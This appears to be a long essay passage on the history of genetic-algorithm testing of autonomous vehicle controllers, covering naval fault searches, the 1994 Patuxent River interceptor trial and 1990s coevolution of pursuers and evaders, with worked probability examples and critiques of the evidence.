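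Grefenstette addressed a related problem in *Genetic Algorithms for Changing Environments* (1992), whose abstract is also in Wiley. He noted that rapid convergence makes a genetic algorithm less able to find regions that suddenly become more attractive. He modified the standard algorithm to keep the population diverse, and his experiments showed "some promise". Repairing a controller changes the environment in this sense, since the same scenarios then get different scores, though Grefenstette wasn't writing about testing. The simplest alternative, restarting from a random population after each repair, takes more simulator time.

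### Failures that happen by chance

Simulated wind gusts and sensor noise can mislead the search for failures in particular, because that search favours very mild faults.

Suppose the hypothetical aircraft lands badly 5 per cent of the time with no faults. If the search runs 1,000 scenarios with negligible faults, once each, about 50 will end in bad landings by chance. Because their faults are so mild, these 50 will get the highest fitness in the population, and the genetic algorithm will build the next generation from scenarios in which the faults had no effect.

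The tester can run each promising scenario again. If the faults are harmless, the chance of five or more bad landings in 10 further runs is about 6 in 100,000. Running every scenario ten times would make the whole search take ten times as long, so it is more efficient to repeat only the most promising ones. Repeated runs also help to check faults that the controller appears to tolerate. A scenario that makes the aircraft crash half the time has an even chance of looking safe in a single run, but only about 1 chance in 1,000 of producing 10 good landings in a row.

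### How good was the evidence?

In 1992 Schultz and his colleagues said their "preliminary evidence" suggested that the method was an effective alternative to manual testing. The abstract in Wiley mentions one controller and gives no figures. In the 1993 abstract they say, more specifically, that they had found both kinds of fault set, but again give no figures. This is reasonable evidence that the search could be made to work on a simulated vehicle, but much weaker evidence that it worked better than the alternatives.

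To show that the genetic algorithm could replace manual testing, the researchers would need to give experienced test engineers the same simulator and a similar amount of time, then compare the results. The comparison should include the time spent setting up the search, which involves listing the possible faults, writing code to simulate them, choosing a severity scale and designing the fitness function. The algorithm can combine faults in ways that no engineer would think of, but only using the kinds of faults on that list.

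They would also need to compare the search with random testing, which is much easier to arrange because a computer can draw scenarios at random and run the same number of episodes. Neither abstract mentions such a comparison, and without one it is hard to know how much selection, crossover and mutation contributed. If 1 per cent of all scenarios expose a weakness, 300 random runs have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, so a genetic algorithm is hardly necessary. If only one scenario in a million does, 10,000 random runs have about a 1 per cent chance. A genetic algorithm could do far better, but only if the scores of less serious failures lead it towards the rare one.

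A later study, *Automated Search-Based Robustness Testing for Autonomous Vehicle Software*, made this comparison for a simulated unmanned aircraft that had to fly through an entryway. Its test cases also consisted of starting conditions and faults. It compared a genetic algorithm and surrogate-based optimisation with Monte Carlo testing, which draws cases at random and which the paper described as the most common method. Surrogate-based optimisation fits a quick approximate model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next cases. Both search methods beat random testing at finding the single most challenging case and on a measure that covered a whole set of cases.

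The researchers also ran every combination of settings, so they could check their answers. This makes the comparison unusually reliable, but testers least need a search when the space is small enough to test exhaustively. The result supports what Schultz and his colleagues suggested in 1992, though it comes from a different vehicle and controller and does not show how well their own search performed.

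The two abstracts also contain no assessment of the failures by the designers of the 1992 controller and no mention of a repair. Finding a crash would be much less useful if the designers already knew about it or considered it impossible in practice than if it led to a repair.

Davies and colleagues, who also tested for the Navy, cited the 1992 paper in 1994, when they tried a genetic algorithm at Patuxent River. They wrote that nobody had previously used genetic algorithms for testing, but the 1992 paper and work by Xanthakis and colleagues on ordinary software from the same year both contradict this.

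### From the simulator to the vehicle

Even if the search finds a pair of mild faults that makes the simulated aircraft crash every time, the real aircraft may still land safely. The result carries over only if the simulated faults resemble real ones, the simulated aircraft responds to its controls much as the real one does, and the scenario is possible.

Some failures are more likely than others to carry over from the simulator to the real aircraft. If the controller keeps descending because it relies on one faulty height sensor while two other sensors disagree, the weakness is in its logic. An engineer can feed the same readings to the actual flight computer and check whether it issues the same commands. If the simulated aircraft misses the runway by two metres after a long turn, the outcome may depend on how accurately the simulator models drag. The engineer can rerun the scenario with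 slightly different values for the aircraft's weight, drag and control delays. A failure that disappears when the drag changes by 5 per cent may still be real, but it is less urgent than one that persists through all these changes.

Searching for crashes makes simulator errors more important. Suppose that 1 per cent of 100,000 scenarios cause a crash only because of a mistake in the simulator, while another 0.1 per cent would also crash the real aircraft. The simulator is right about 99 per cent of all scenarios, but 1,000 of the 1,100 that end in a crash are false alarms. The search will concentrate on those 1,100 and cannot distinguish the 100 real ones. The genetic algorithm makes the tester's job harder because it is good at exploiting a simulator's regularities, as it had already done in SAMUEL's training runs.

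It is more dangerous for the simulator to understate the effects of faults than to overstate them. A false alarm takes up some of an engineer's time and perhaps leads to an unnecessary repair, but the opposite error may make it appear that the aircraft can tolerate a set of faults that would destroy it. The search for tolerated faults will select such scenarios.

In 1992, Schultz and Grefenstette addressed this problem in learning by using a simulation that was more variable and noisier than the real world. According to the abstract in Wiley, they were still investigating how well the learned behaviours worked in reality.

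Their argument applies to the search for tolerated faults but not to the search for failures. If an aircraft tolerates a set of faults in a simulator with stronger gusts and worse sensors than in reality, it will probably tolerate them in reality too, so the extra difficulty provides a margin of safety. In a search for failures, the extra difficulty produces more false alarms, because some aircraft that would land in real weather will crash in the simulator. A tester could therefore use a harsher simulator to look for tolerated faults and the most accurate one available to look for failures. Using a harsher simulator, however, assumes that more noise makes the task harder, which is not always true.

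Another 1992 paper from the laboratory, *An Approach to Anytime Learning*, suggests a different way to search for faults. Grefenstette and Ramsey described a system that keeps learning in a simulator while the vehicle or other agent is operating. A monitor compares the simulator with the real environment and can correct the simulator, after which learning starts again. They tested one part of this design on a cat-and-mouse game. A tester could use the same cycle by correcting the simulator with measurements from the vehicle and then repeating the fault search. The new search would no longer find some of the earlier failures, and it might find new ones.

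The most direct check is to try the scenarios on a real vehicle. Schultz and his colleagues described their method as working within a simulator, but later naval testers also ran scenarios in the water. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, used simulations to find situations in which a small change greatly altered the behaviour of an uncrewed underwater vehicle, then helped to turn some of them into field tests at the Navy's Keyport testing facility. The tests covered five kinds of change, including whether the vehicle entered a forbidden area and whether it abandoned its mission. Even a field test may be inconclusive if it is run only once. In Mullins's simulations, small errors in the vehicle's estimate of its own position could greatly change when it turned for home, so the same scenario could end differently from one run to the next.

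## The flight testers' trial at Patuxent River, 1994

Flight testers at the Naval Air Warfare Center in Patuxent River tried a similar search in 1994, but they meant it for a different kind of software, airborne systems that contained artificial intelligence. The Office of Naval Technology was helping to pay for a facility to test such systems. Davies and colleagues worked on one part of it, a genetic algorithm that would automatically find the cases a system handled worst. They called this running the algorithm "in reverse" because its usual purpose was to find good solutions, such as a way for a plane to escape a missile.

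### The Pilot's Associate as a test problem

Their main example of a system that needed such tests was the Pilot's Associate, an electronic adviser for fighter pilots in combat. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, developed it jointly with the Air Force. Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992), the proceedings of a workshop on such advisers, dates the programme to 1985.

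*The Pilot's Associate* (1987) describes the system as a network of cooperating expert systems. It had five parts, according to *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991). One assessed the situation outside the aircraft, and another checked the aircraft's own systems. A tactics planner and a mission planner dealt with immediate threats and their effects on the plan the pilot was given before take-off. The fifth part was the interface to the pilot.

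Advice is harder to test than a steering command. An autopilot told to fly due north is clearly in error if it flies five degrees off, but two experienced pilots may disagree about whether an adviser was right to recommend turning away from a threat. Gilstrap, in *Validation and Verification of Expert Systems*, pointed out that developers often built expert systems as a series of prototypes without requirements, which left testers nothing to check them against. It was also hard to verify that the knowledge base, the rules and facts taken from specialists, was accurate and complete, and a missing rule leaves no faulty line of code to find.

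Differences between pilots make testing harder. Rouse, Geddes and Hammer (1990), in *Computer-aided fighter pilots*, wrote that the Pilot's Associate tailored its responses to the pilot's flying style, so the same attack might produce different advice for two pilots. The knowledge base would also keep changing. Miller and Riley of Honeywell, in a paper in Taylor and Reising's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1995), noted that new tactics and equipment alter the usefulness of existing plans. Honeywell had a tool that derived new plans from pilots' behaviour in a simulator, and it cut the time to develop a plan from about a week to about an hour. Testers would then have more to retest, because every new plan can interact with the old ones.

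Lockheed's team tested the Pilot's Associate in several ways, from checks of single software units to simulated combat and trials with pilots. But Davies and colleagues saw no rigorous method for testing such systems. They called the number of possible test cases "practically infinite", and thought the same was true of conventional software such as the F/A-18 fighter's digital flight controls. They wanted a way to pick the difficult cases.

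Specialists at a workshop in Cambridge, England, in September 1994 also saw a gap. One discussion group recorded that there were no methods for designing and testing a pilot and an electronic adviser as a team. Another gave high priority to the question of how an adviser could be "flight and combat certified". Taylor and Reising printed both groups' reports in the same proceedings.

The Air Force had finished its Pilot's Associate programmes in 1991 and 1992, according to Miller and Riley, and by 1994 the Army was developing a successor for helicopters. Miller and Riley wrote that no such system had yet been used extensively. The Patuxent River testers were therefore preparing for software that might arrive later.

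### Evolving an interceptor's flight path

Davies and colleagues wrote their genetic algorithm in C++ on a Macintosh II desktop computer. They first tried it on an abstract geometric problem, where it found the best answer after examining less than 2 per cent of the possibilities. If there was only one best answer, random sampling would have examined about half of them on average. The result was encouraging, but it is weak evidence about larger problems, because 2 per cent of 10^20 possibilities is still 2 × 10^18.

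The next task was to evolve the flight path of a hostile interceptor attacking a friendly fighter escort. Each member of the population was one path, divided into legs and encoded as values for thrust, roll, pitch and yaw at successive points in time. Roll tilts the wings, pitch raises or lowers the nose, and yaw swings the nose left or right. If each leg had one set of these four values, a five-leg path needed 20 numbers and a ten-leg path needed 40. Even with ten settings for each number, doubling the legs from five to ten would raise the number of possible paths from 10^20 to 10^40.

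The fitness function, which Davies and colleagues called the evaluation function, gave lower scores to better attacks. Their first version measured only straight-line distance. The population converged quickly, but on unrealistic paths, some with negative altitudes because the formula did not account for the ground.

They then used a Jane's manual, a standard military equipment reference, to set limits on values such as the aircraft's speed. The new formula measured the distance to a computed intercept point, where the interceptor would meet its target, and favoured a low angle-off during the last leg. Angle-off, the angle between the interceptor's and the escort's headings, is 0 degrees when they fly in the same direction and 180 degrees when they meet head-on. The paths became "interesting but still simplistic".

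The search scored each path with this formula, and neither the Pilot's Associate nor any other expert system took part in the experiment. The paper describes no reaction by the escort. A low score meant that the path was a good attack by the testers' own criteria, so the search could not have found a weakness in anyone's software. In the Naval Research Laboratory's fault search, by contrast, the score depended on how well the simulated vehicle performed. The formula was still a sensible first step, because the testers knew roughly what a good attack looked like and could check whether the algorithm found one.

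### Which paths to replace

Most of the experiments compared rules for replacing old paths with new ones. In "generational" renewal, a full set of offspring replaces the whole population. In "partial" renewal, the algorithm breeds two offspring at a time, and they replace either the two worst paths or two random ones. Another setting accepts offspring only if they are genetically unique, which keeps the population from filling with clones.

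| Rule | Five legs, population of 20 | Ten legs, population of 20 and then 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the two worst | Low scores from the start, very rapid convergence | Very high scores, then a drop to the middle range |
| Replace two at random | High scores, with a sharp late improvement in one run | Very high scores, with a change of paths at some point |
| Replace the whole population | No result given | Scores jump around in the middle range, almost twice the run time |

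The best path is safe under the partial rule that always removes the two worst. If the rule removes two out of 20 at random, the best path has a 10 per cent chance of being lost in each round, and an even chance of being lost within about seven rounds. In a population of 100, it would take about 34 rounds to reach even odds. Some of the path's settings may survive in its offspring, but Davies and colleagues blamed the high scores on the temporary loss of good genetic information.

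Removing the worst paths concentrates the search on refining solutions that are already good. Random replacement also has an advantage, because it can keep poor paths that may lead to better ones, which may explain the run that improved late. The paper doesn't give the number of times the testers repeated each run, so luck could account for some of the differences.

They recommended large populations with generational or random replacement for "off-line" tests. For better "on-line performance" they preferred small populations, replacing the worst members and allowing only unique offspring. They probably took the terms from De Jong's 1975 thesis, which they cited. In it, on-line performance is the average of everything the search tries, and off-line performance depends on the best result found so far. Off-line performance is usually more important to a tester with a simulator, because a harmless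 test case uses only computer time.

### Three kinds of weakness

Davies and colleagues argued that a tester has to consider what kinds of weakness a system is likely to have before judging whether a genetic algorithm can find them. They listed three ways performance could vary with the test inputs.

- It may change smoothly. Their example is the probability that a shot destroys its target, which depends on the attacker's position in the "lethal cone", a region around the target from which a shot is likely to succeed.
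- It may drop abruptly, as when a pulsed Doppler radar loses a target that is flying at a "blind speed".
- It may have a less abrupt local dip. They gave no example, but one might be an adviser that warns the pilot two seconds late when an attacker approaches from slightly below.

A smooth decline suits a genetic algorithm best. If an attack from 40 degrees off the target's tail works better than one from 50 degrees, and one from 30 degrees works better still, selection can move the population toward more effective attacks. A local dip has a slope only nearby, and a population that has settled around a larger weakness may never reach it.

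A blind speed gives the search no slope at all. A pulsed Doppler radar detects movement from the way the echo changes between one pulse and the next. If the target moves exactly half a wavelength between pulses, the round trip changes by a whole wavelength and the echo looks like that of a stationary object. The radar filters out such echoes to get rid of the ground, and the target disappears with them. The lowest blind speed is

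v = wavelength × pulses per second / 2

For a radar on the ground with a wavelength of 3 centimetres and 10,000 pulses per second, v is 150 metres per second.

If the filter hides targets within 5 metres per second of that speed, and an interceptor flying straight at the radar can fly at any speed from 100 to 280 metres per second, a random speed has a 1 in 18 chance of being hidden. A set of 100 random tests would almost certainly include a hidden speed. But if the defence fails only when the interceptor stays hidden for five legs in a row, with a separate speed for each leg, only about one random path in 1.9 million would expose the weakness. A path that is hidden for four legs gets the same score as one that is never hidden, so selection does not favour it.

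The tester could fix this by giving partial credit for each second the target stays hidden, but would first have to suspect that the radar is the problem, which is part of what the search was meant to reveal. Later search-based testing methods offer other remedies.

### Why the search missed the lethal cone

Davies and colleagues reported an experiment on only the first, smooth kind of weakness. They scored each path on its distance to the intercept point, on a low angle-off in the last moments, and, only when the range fell below two miles, on whether the interceptor was inside the target's 60-degree lethal cone.

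The population quickly settled in local optima and did not find the cone in the time allowed. They wrote that the algorithm spent its time learning "that it must close on the target" rather than how to do so. Any fighter pilot already knows this, so it was of no interest to a tester.

They blamed how they had set up the problem. The encoding allowed almost any path through the region, including every path away from the escort, and the formula gave credit for approaching and for keeping the target's bearing. The algorithm first had to find how combinations of thrust, roll, pitch and yaw bring one aircraft near another, and only then could the position inside the cone affect the score.

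The target was small, by a rough calculation. If the cone is 60 degrees across and two miles long, it fills about 0.1 per cent of a region 20 miles long, 20 miles wide and 5 miles high centred on the escort, so about one random end point in 900 lies inside it. If the interceptor's heading must also be within 30 degrees of the escort's, the chance falls to about one in 13,000. Credit for approaching helps the search to reach the last two miles, but beyond that range the formula gives no information about where the cone is.

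The two-mile rule could even make things worse. The paper does not give the formula's weights, but if each mile added 1,000 points, and an interceptor within two miles but outside the cone got a penalty of 1,000, a path ending 2.1 miles away would score 2,100. A path ending 1.5 miles away on the wrong side of the escort would score 2,500, which is worse, although it may need only one more turn to reach the cone. The population would then gather just outside the two-mile limit.

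Davies and colleagues recognised that genetic algorithms take longest on "needle-in-the-haystack" problems. They were confident that a longer run would have found the cone, though inefficiently. This is plausible, since mutation can in principle produce any path, but their computer was too slow for extended runs and they did not test it. The result is also discouraging for the method, because they had chosen the cone to represent the easiest kind of weakness. The cone was smooth only near the target, so from further away it was also a needle-in-the-haystack problem.

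### What a tester's tool would need

The failures led Davies and colleagues to three requirements for a usable tool. The first was to exclude unrealisable scenarios, meaning test cases that the simulator accepts but that could not occur in the real world. In the experiments, a path below zero altitude received a bad score but still entered the population. They wanted the program to reject such a path as soon as it was generated.

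Rejecting impossible paths before simulating them can save a lot of time. If each leg has a 20 per cent chance of making the path impossible, only 33 per cent of random five-leg paths are possible, and only 11 per cent of ten-leg paths. With an expert system in the loop, each rejection would avoid a slow simulation. The program would still have to work out each path before rejecting it, because whether the aircraft ends up underground doesn't depend on any single value of thrust or pitch.

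Davies and colleagues left the tester to decide what counts as impossible. A wrong limit can hide failures. If a reference book understates an enemy aircraft's top speed, for example, the search will never try speeds above the published figure. The tester also has to exclude impossible flight paths while still allowing sensor readings that report them. An aircraft cannot fly below the ground, but a wrongly set altimeter can report that it does, and an adviser should cope with that reading.

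Their second requirement was to fix the parts of a test that should not vary. If every test should begin with the escort at a certain height and heading, the algorithm wastes effort by changing them. They suggested that the encoding could leave out the fixed detail and use higher-level descriptions. Each leg could, for instance, be one of eight manoeuvres, such as "turn towards the target" or "descend behind it". Five legs would then allow only 8^5 = 32,768 paths, few enough to run in full on a reasonably fast simulator. The algorithm would no longer have to learn how to approach a target, but it could never find an attack that needed a manoeuvre not on the list.

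The third is to save snapshots of the population. A small local weakness may matter to a tester as much as the worst case, but a long run tends to lose it. If 40 of 100 paths exploit a late warning in generation 30, all of them may be gone by generation 60 because another attack scores better. Davies and colleagues proposed that the program save the population whenever its overall fitness varied by more than a user-set limit.

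This trigger would detect a weakness that many paths exploit, but would probably miss one that only one path has begun to exploit, because a 20 per cent improvement in one path's score out of 100 changes the average by only about 0.2 per cent. Saving every path with its score would be safer. For 100 ten-leg paths over 400 generations, this would take 1.6 million numbers, or about 6 megabytes at four bytes each, which would fit on an ordinary hard disk of 1994.

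Davies and colleagues cited the Naval Research Laboratory's 1992 paper but never discussed it, even though the laboratory had already connected its search to a simulated vehicle and its controller, a step the flight testers still had to take.

When they wrote the paper, the flight testers were moving the program to a faster Silicon Graphics workstation and expected to add the snapshots and a way to exclude unrealisable cases. No follow-up paper is known, and it is unclear whether they ever ran the search against an expert system.

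## Coevolving pursuers and evaders in the 1990s

The flight testers' interceptor attacked an escort that did not react, and the enemy pilot in the Naval Research Laboratory's dogfighting task followed fixed rules. A real opponent would probably change tactics after losing a few fights. In the 1990s several researchers simulated this adaptation with competitive coevolution, in which two populations evolve and each side's fitness depends on its results against the other. The opponent then serves as the test case, and ideally becomes harder to beat as the controller improves.

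Coevolution makes scores harder to interpret. SAMUEL's planes learned to escape more often from a missile that never changed, so their controllers had clearly improved. If the missiles had also evolved, the escape rate could have stayed at 50 per cent for 200 generations while both sides became much better, or risen because the missiles got worse. *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests* (Bongard and Lipson, 2005) calls this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The paper distinguishes a candidate's subjective fitness, which is its score against the opponents it happens to meet, from its objective fitness on a fixed scale. In coevolution, selection acts only on subjective fitness.

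### Test cases as parasites

*Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) describes the best-known early experiment, which involved no vehicles. Hillis evolved test cases against small sorting programs on a Connection Machine, a 65,536-processor computer that his company built.

The programs were sorting networks, which sort a sequence of numbers using a fixed list of comparisons. Each step compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. To sort three numbers, a network can compare positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. The aim is to use as few comparisons as possible. For 16 numbers, the record fell from 65 comparisons in 1962 to 60 in 1969. Experts had thought that 65, and later 63, could not be beaten.

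A sorting network is easy to check, because one that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s will sort any sequence. For 16 numbers, that means 2^16 = 65,536 tests. A few random tests can still easily miss a flaw. Without its last comparison, the three-number network sorts seven of the eight possible sequences and fails only on 110, which comes out as 101.

Hillis first evolved the networks alone, scoring each by the share of randomly sampled sequences it sorted. He ran 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations on a grid, where each mated with its near neighbours. The best working network had 65 comparisons. He found that the runs got stuck in local optima, and that after the first few generations almost every network passed most of the tests, so those tests used up computer time without showing which networks were better.

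He then added a second population, the "parasites". Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test sequences, scored by how many of them the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. If many networks shared a flaw, parasites that exposed it had more offspring, and the networks with the flaw lost their advantage. The best network from these runs had 61 comparisons, one more than the record low.

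Hillis reported that the runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but he gave only the best network for each method and did not say how many runs he had made. He also gave all the networks a head start by filling their first 32 comparisons with a pattern that most of the best known networks share. The result is still good evidence that evolving the tests can help a search escape local optima. Relative scores were also unusually safe to use here because a finished network, unlike a vehicle controller, can be checked completely by running it on all 65,536 sequences.

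### The game of tag

Reynolds, who worked for the games company Electronic Arts, applied competitive scoring to steering in his 1994 paper *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*. He used genetic programming, a form of genetic algorithm in which the candidates are small computer programs.

Two simulated vehicles play tag on an empty plane. The one that is "it" chases the other, and they swap roles when it comes within one vehicle length. At each step, the program controlling a vehicle receives the opponent's relative position and chooses an angle to turn. The vehicles have no momentum and can turn instantly by any amount. A game lasts 25 steps, and a player's score is the share of steps in which it is not "it". Each new program played four games against each of six opponents drawn at random from the population, so a score of 50 per cent meant only that it was about as good as the rest.

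Reynolds used one population rather than two because every program could both chase and flee. In most of his seven runs, though, each program had one part for pursuit and another for evasion, and crossover exchanged code only between parts of the same kind. He described the effect as two separate gene pools.

In the first run both vehicles moved at the same speed. Many early evaders drove straight ahead, which works well if the pursuer starts behind. Later a better evader appeared, with a rule that amounts to max(0, y), where y is the distance to the pursuer measured forwards. If the pursuer is behind, y is negative, so the rule gives 0 and the vehicle drives straight on. If the pursuer is 2.3 units ahead, the vehicle turns by 2.3 full revolutions, which leaves it pointing 108 degrees from its old heading. The evader therefore spins more or less at random until the pursuer is behind, then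 flees. No pursuer of equal speed could close the gap to this evader. The pursuers became good at catching incompetent evaders, which removed those evaders from the population and left only the ones the pursuers could not catch.

Reynolds then made the pursuer 25 per cent faster, and both pursuit and evasion improved. The game is simple enough to have a known best strategy, in which the pursuer turns straight towards the evader and the evader turns directly away. Reynolds kept a player using this strategy out of the evolution and used it only to measure progress. This optimal player scored 93 per cent against the first random programs. Its score had dropped to about 60 per cent after 22,000 programs, and then drifted down to between 55 and 60. At the end of the run, after about 215,000 programs, one of the best evolved programs scored 49.3 per cent in 100 games against the optimal player.

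The winning program steered almost perfectly when it was chasing a vehicle in front of it or fleeing one behind it, which was the situation in most steps of most games. In other positions it made a rough turn that soon put the opponent in front of it or behind it as needed. There was little selection pressure to improve these turns, because mistakes in them hardly affected the score in a 25-step game.

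Chance was a problem here too, as it is in a noisy fault search. A mediocre program could get a high score by drawing weak opponents and lucky starting positions, then fill the population with its offspring. To prevent this, Reynolds removed programs at random half the time, so even the top scorer would eventually disappear unless its descendants kept winning. The contests also took a lot of computing time. One program's 24 games took 7 to 12 seconds on a Macintosh workstation, so the run with 215,000 programs needed 17 to 30 days on a single machine.

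### Animals, robots and fighters

Geoffrey Miller and Dave Cliff, at the University of Sussex, were interested in how animals chase each other. Miller and Cliff (1994) argued that pursuit and evasion were worth simulating because they demand continuous control and produce some of the most common arms races in nature. They also described "protean" behaviour, in which an animal moves unpredictably to make itself harder to catch. A tester should expect an evolved opponent to do the same, so a single run against one is weak evidence of how well a controller performs.

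Cliff and Miller published their experiments in 1995 and 1996. Their simulated world had momentum and continuous time, so a vehicle could not reverse direction instantly as it could in Reynolds's game. They evolved separate populations of pursuers and evaders controlled by neural networks, and the positions of the eyes also evolved. Pursuers usually ended up with eyes at the front, and evaders with eyes that pointed sideways or backwards. Both populations started from random controllers and became good at pursuit or evasion, but Cliff and Miller found that each was specially adapted to its current opponents' behavior.

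The same approach also worked on small wheeled robots. In *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada coevolved a predator with vision and a faster prey that had only short-range proximity sensors. Efficient chasing and escaping appeared within a few generations. Robots are a more demanding test than simulated points moving in two dimensions, but a contest between two miniature robots is still far from a test of an aircraft.

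At the Naval Research Laboratory in 1996, Grefenstette and Robert Daley studied several ways to coevolve the strategies of robots in a simulated world with many agents. Later work there turned to cooperation. In *Heterogeneity in the Coevolved Behaviors of Mobile Robots*, Potter, Meeden and Schultz coevolved the controllers of a robot team and looked at when the team benefits from specialists. The laboratory used coevolution to design controllers, not to test them.

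The nearest military case is a series of studies by Robert Smith, who had already coevolved strategies for the board game Othello, and Bruce Dike of the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. They evolved rules for a simulated X-31, an experimental fighter that could manoeuvre at angles where other aircraft stall. At first its opponent used fixed tactics, and in later experiments both pilots learned. Smith and Dike wanted to discover new manoeuvres, much as a test pilot discovers what an unfamiliar aircraft can do, and cared less about whether the rules were optimal. When both sides learned, they found the results hard to interpret because of the Red Queen effect. They had no simple optimal pilot to compare the results against, and anyone testing a real air-combat controller would lack one too.

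### Going round in circles

Relative scores can also hide a lack of progress. For example, a population might have three strategies, where A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. Two players with the same strategy draw. A win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. If the population starts with 60 per cent A, 30 per cent B and 10 per cent C, A's expected score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.60. B's is 0.25 and C's is 0.65. If each strategy's share of the next generation is proportional to its current share times its score, the population changes as follows.

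| Generation | A (per cent) | B (per cent) | C (per cent) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 43 | 2 | 55 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 13 | 87 | 0.5 |
| 13 | 0.01 | 89 | 11 | 0.5 |

C takes over because it beats A. B then takes over because it beats C, which favors A again. In a real population of 100, A would have died out by about generation 9, and mutation would have to produce it again. The players in generation 40 may be no better than those in generation 1, but someone watching the run could easily mistake the series of takeovers for an arms race, because each new strategy beats the one it replaces.

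Simione and Nolfi (2019) describe such cycles, in which similar strategies are repeatedly dropped and rediscovered, as the most common outcome of competitive coevolution. They distinguish improvement against current opponents (local progress), against earlier opponents (historical progress), and against opponents the candidate has never met (global progress). They concluded that no experiment up to then had shown long-term global progress. Later experiments with simulated robots reportedly showed it, but for only one of the four algorithms compared.

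This is consistent with Reynolds's results, in which the players clearly improved against an outside standard. Tag on a flat, empty surface has one best strategy that is hard to exploit, so the population could improve toward it. Air combat may be more like the three-strategy example. A pilot who turns hard as soon as a missile appears may evade a simple missile but lose to one that predicts the turn. That missile may then miss a pilot who flies straight for a few seconds.

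### When one side always wins

If every pursuer loses every chase, they all score 0, and the search is stuck on a plateau. Bongard and Lipson call this disengagement. Both populations then drift at random until one changes the balance.

Reynolds's equal-speed run came close to this. Pursuers could still get some credit by catching the worst evaders, but once those were gone, selecting by score could not lead to a pursuer that caught good ones.

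Disengagement is especially likely when one side's task is much easier than the other's, and breaking a controller can be much easier than writing one. If fault scenarios and controllers evolved against each other, total engine failure could appear among the scenarios within a few generations. Every controller would then crash, and all would get the same score. The Naval Research Laboratory avoided unsurvivable scenarios by searching for minimal faults, which partly solves this problem.

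A remedy from 2002 makes the opponents milder. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) takes its idea from natural parasites, which do not always kill their hosts. Instead of giving the top score to a parasite that defeats everyone, the tester can reward it most for defeating a chosen share v of the hosts. If x is the share it actually defeats, a suitable formula is:

fitness = 2x/v − x²/v²

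With v = 0.5, a scenario that defeats half the controllers scores 1, one that defeats a quarter scores 0.75, and one that defeats all or none scores 0. The scenarios that survive are those that separate better controllers from worse ones. *Learning lessons from the common cold* reports benefits in a simple model, and its results on sorting networks suggest that milder parasites can help in practical problems too. The method is meant to help the losing side, though, and a tester who wants to know the worst that can happen to one finished controller has no reason to favor milder scenarios.

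### Good against these opponents only

A candidate can also improve against its current opponents by exploiting one of their habits, while getting worse against everyone else. In the last run that Reynolds described in detail, some pursuers could steer forwards in only two directions. They could never have caught a good evader, but they did well because many evaders were bad. The best player in that run pursued reasonably well when its opponent was up to 5 units ahead, but very badly when the opponent was further away.

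Cliff and Miller found that their pursuers and evaders were specially adapted to each other's current tactics. SAMUEL's controllers had the same problem, in a simpler simulated world, when the missile always started in the same way. The researchers working with SAMUEL could vary the starting conditions directly. When the opponents evolve, their variety depends on the population, and once a population has converged, the other side faces almost the same contest every time.

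### Checking against the past

To detect cycles and forgotten skills, Cliff and Miller proposed saving the best individual of every generation from both populations. After the run, they test each generation's best pursuer against the best evaders of all earlier generations, and do the same for the evaders. In the three-strategy example, the successive champions are A, C and B. The test would show that B beats the recent champion C but loses to the older champion A, a difference that the ordinary score of 0.5 does not reflect.

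The replay takes a lot of computation. For a run of 500 generations, testing one side's champions against every opposing champion up to their own generation takes 500 × 501 / 2 = 125,250 pairings, and each pairing needs several contests if chance matters. The replay also examines only champions, and a generation's top scorer may have been lucky and not represent the rest. Most importantly, researchers see the cycle only after the run is over, so the replay can diagnose the problem but not fix it.

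In 1997, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew, of the University of California, San Diego, tested three methods of changing the coevolutionary process, using the games Nim and three-dimensional noughts and crosses.

Their "hall of fame" keeps the best individual of each generation, and candidates play a random sample of these old champions as well as current opponents, which works against forgetting. In the three-strategy example, the hall of fame can't make A, B or C any better, because each still beats one of the others and loses to the other. But a new strategy D that beats all three would get a clearly higher score than any of them. Without the hall of fame, D would look no better than B against a current population made up almost entirely of C.

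Competitive fitness sharing protects rare skills. A win against an opponent is worth 1/N, where N is the number of candidates that beat that opponent. A pursuer that catches four slow evaders, each caught by eight pursuers in all, scores 4 × 1/8 = 0.5. A pursuer that catches only one evader, which no other pursuer can catch, scores 1. Under a simple count of wins, the first pursuer would score four times as high as the second, whose unusual skill would probably disappear.

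When there is too little time to play every opponent, shared sampling picks a small group that covers different weaknesses. Suppose one evader escapes from pursuers 1 to 6, another from pursuers 1 to 5, and a third only from pursuers 7 and 8. The first and third make a better pair of tests than the two strongest evaders, because between them they escape from all eight pursuers instead of six.

| Method | What it detects or improves | What it leaves open |
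|---|---|---|
| Replay against ancestors | Detects cycles and forgotten skills | Does not change the evolution |
| Hall of fame | Discourages forgetting old opponents | New kinds of opponent |
| Competitive fitness sharing | Keeps rare skills in the population | Skills that nobody has yet |
| Shared sampling | Gets varied tests from few contests | Weaknesses no opponent exploits |

These methods help with particular problems, but none guarantees a stronger result. In one later comparison, individuals evolved with a hall of fame lost to individuals evolved without it. The hall-of-fame individuals had progressed more steadily over their own history, but against a narrower range of opponents. In Simione and Nolfi's terms, a candidate can make historical progress without much global progress.

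### An evolved opponent as a test

An evolved opponent is useful to a tester because nobody has to list its tactics in advance. The Naval Research Laboratory's fault search depended on an engineer's list of faults, whereas an evolving evader needs only a set of controls. Against the tag player that chased badly beyond 5 units, an evader could learn to stay 6 units away, even though nobody had thought of distance as a weakness. However, an opponent can learn only tactics that work in the simulator, and it may also learn to win by exploiting a mistake in the simulated physics.

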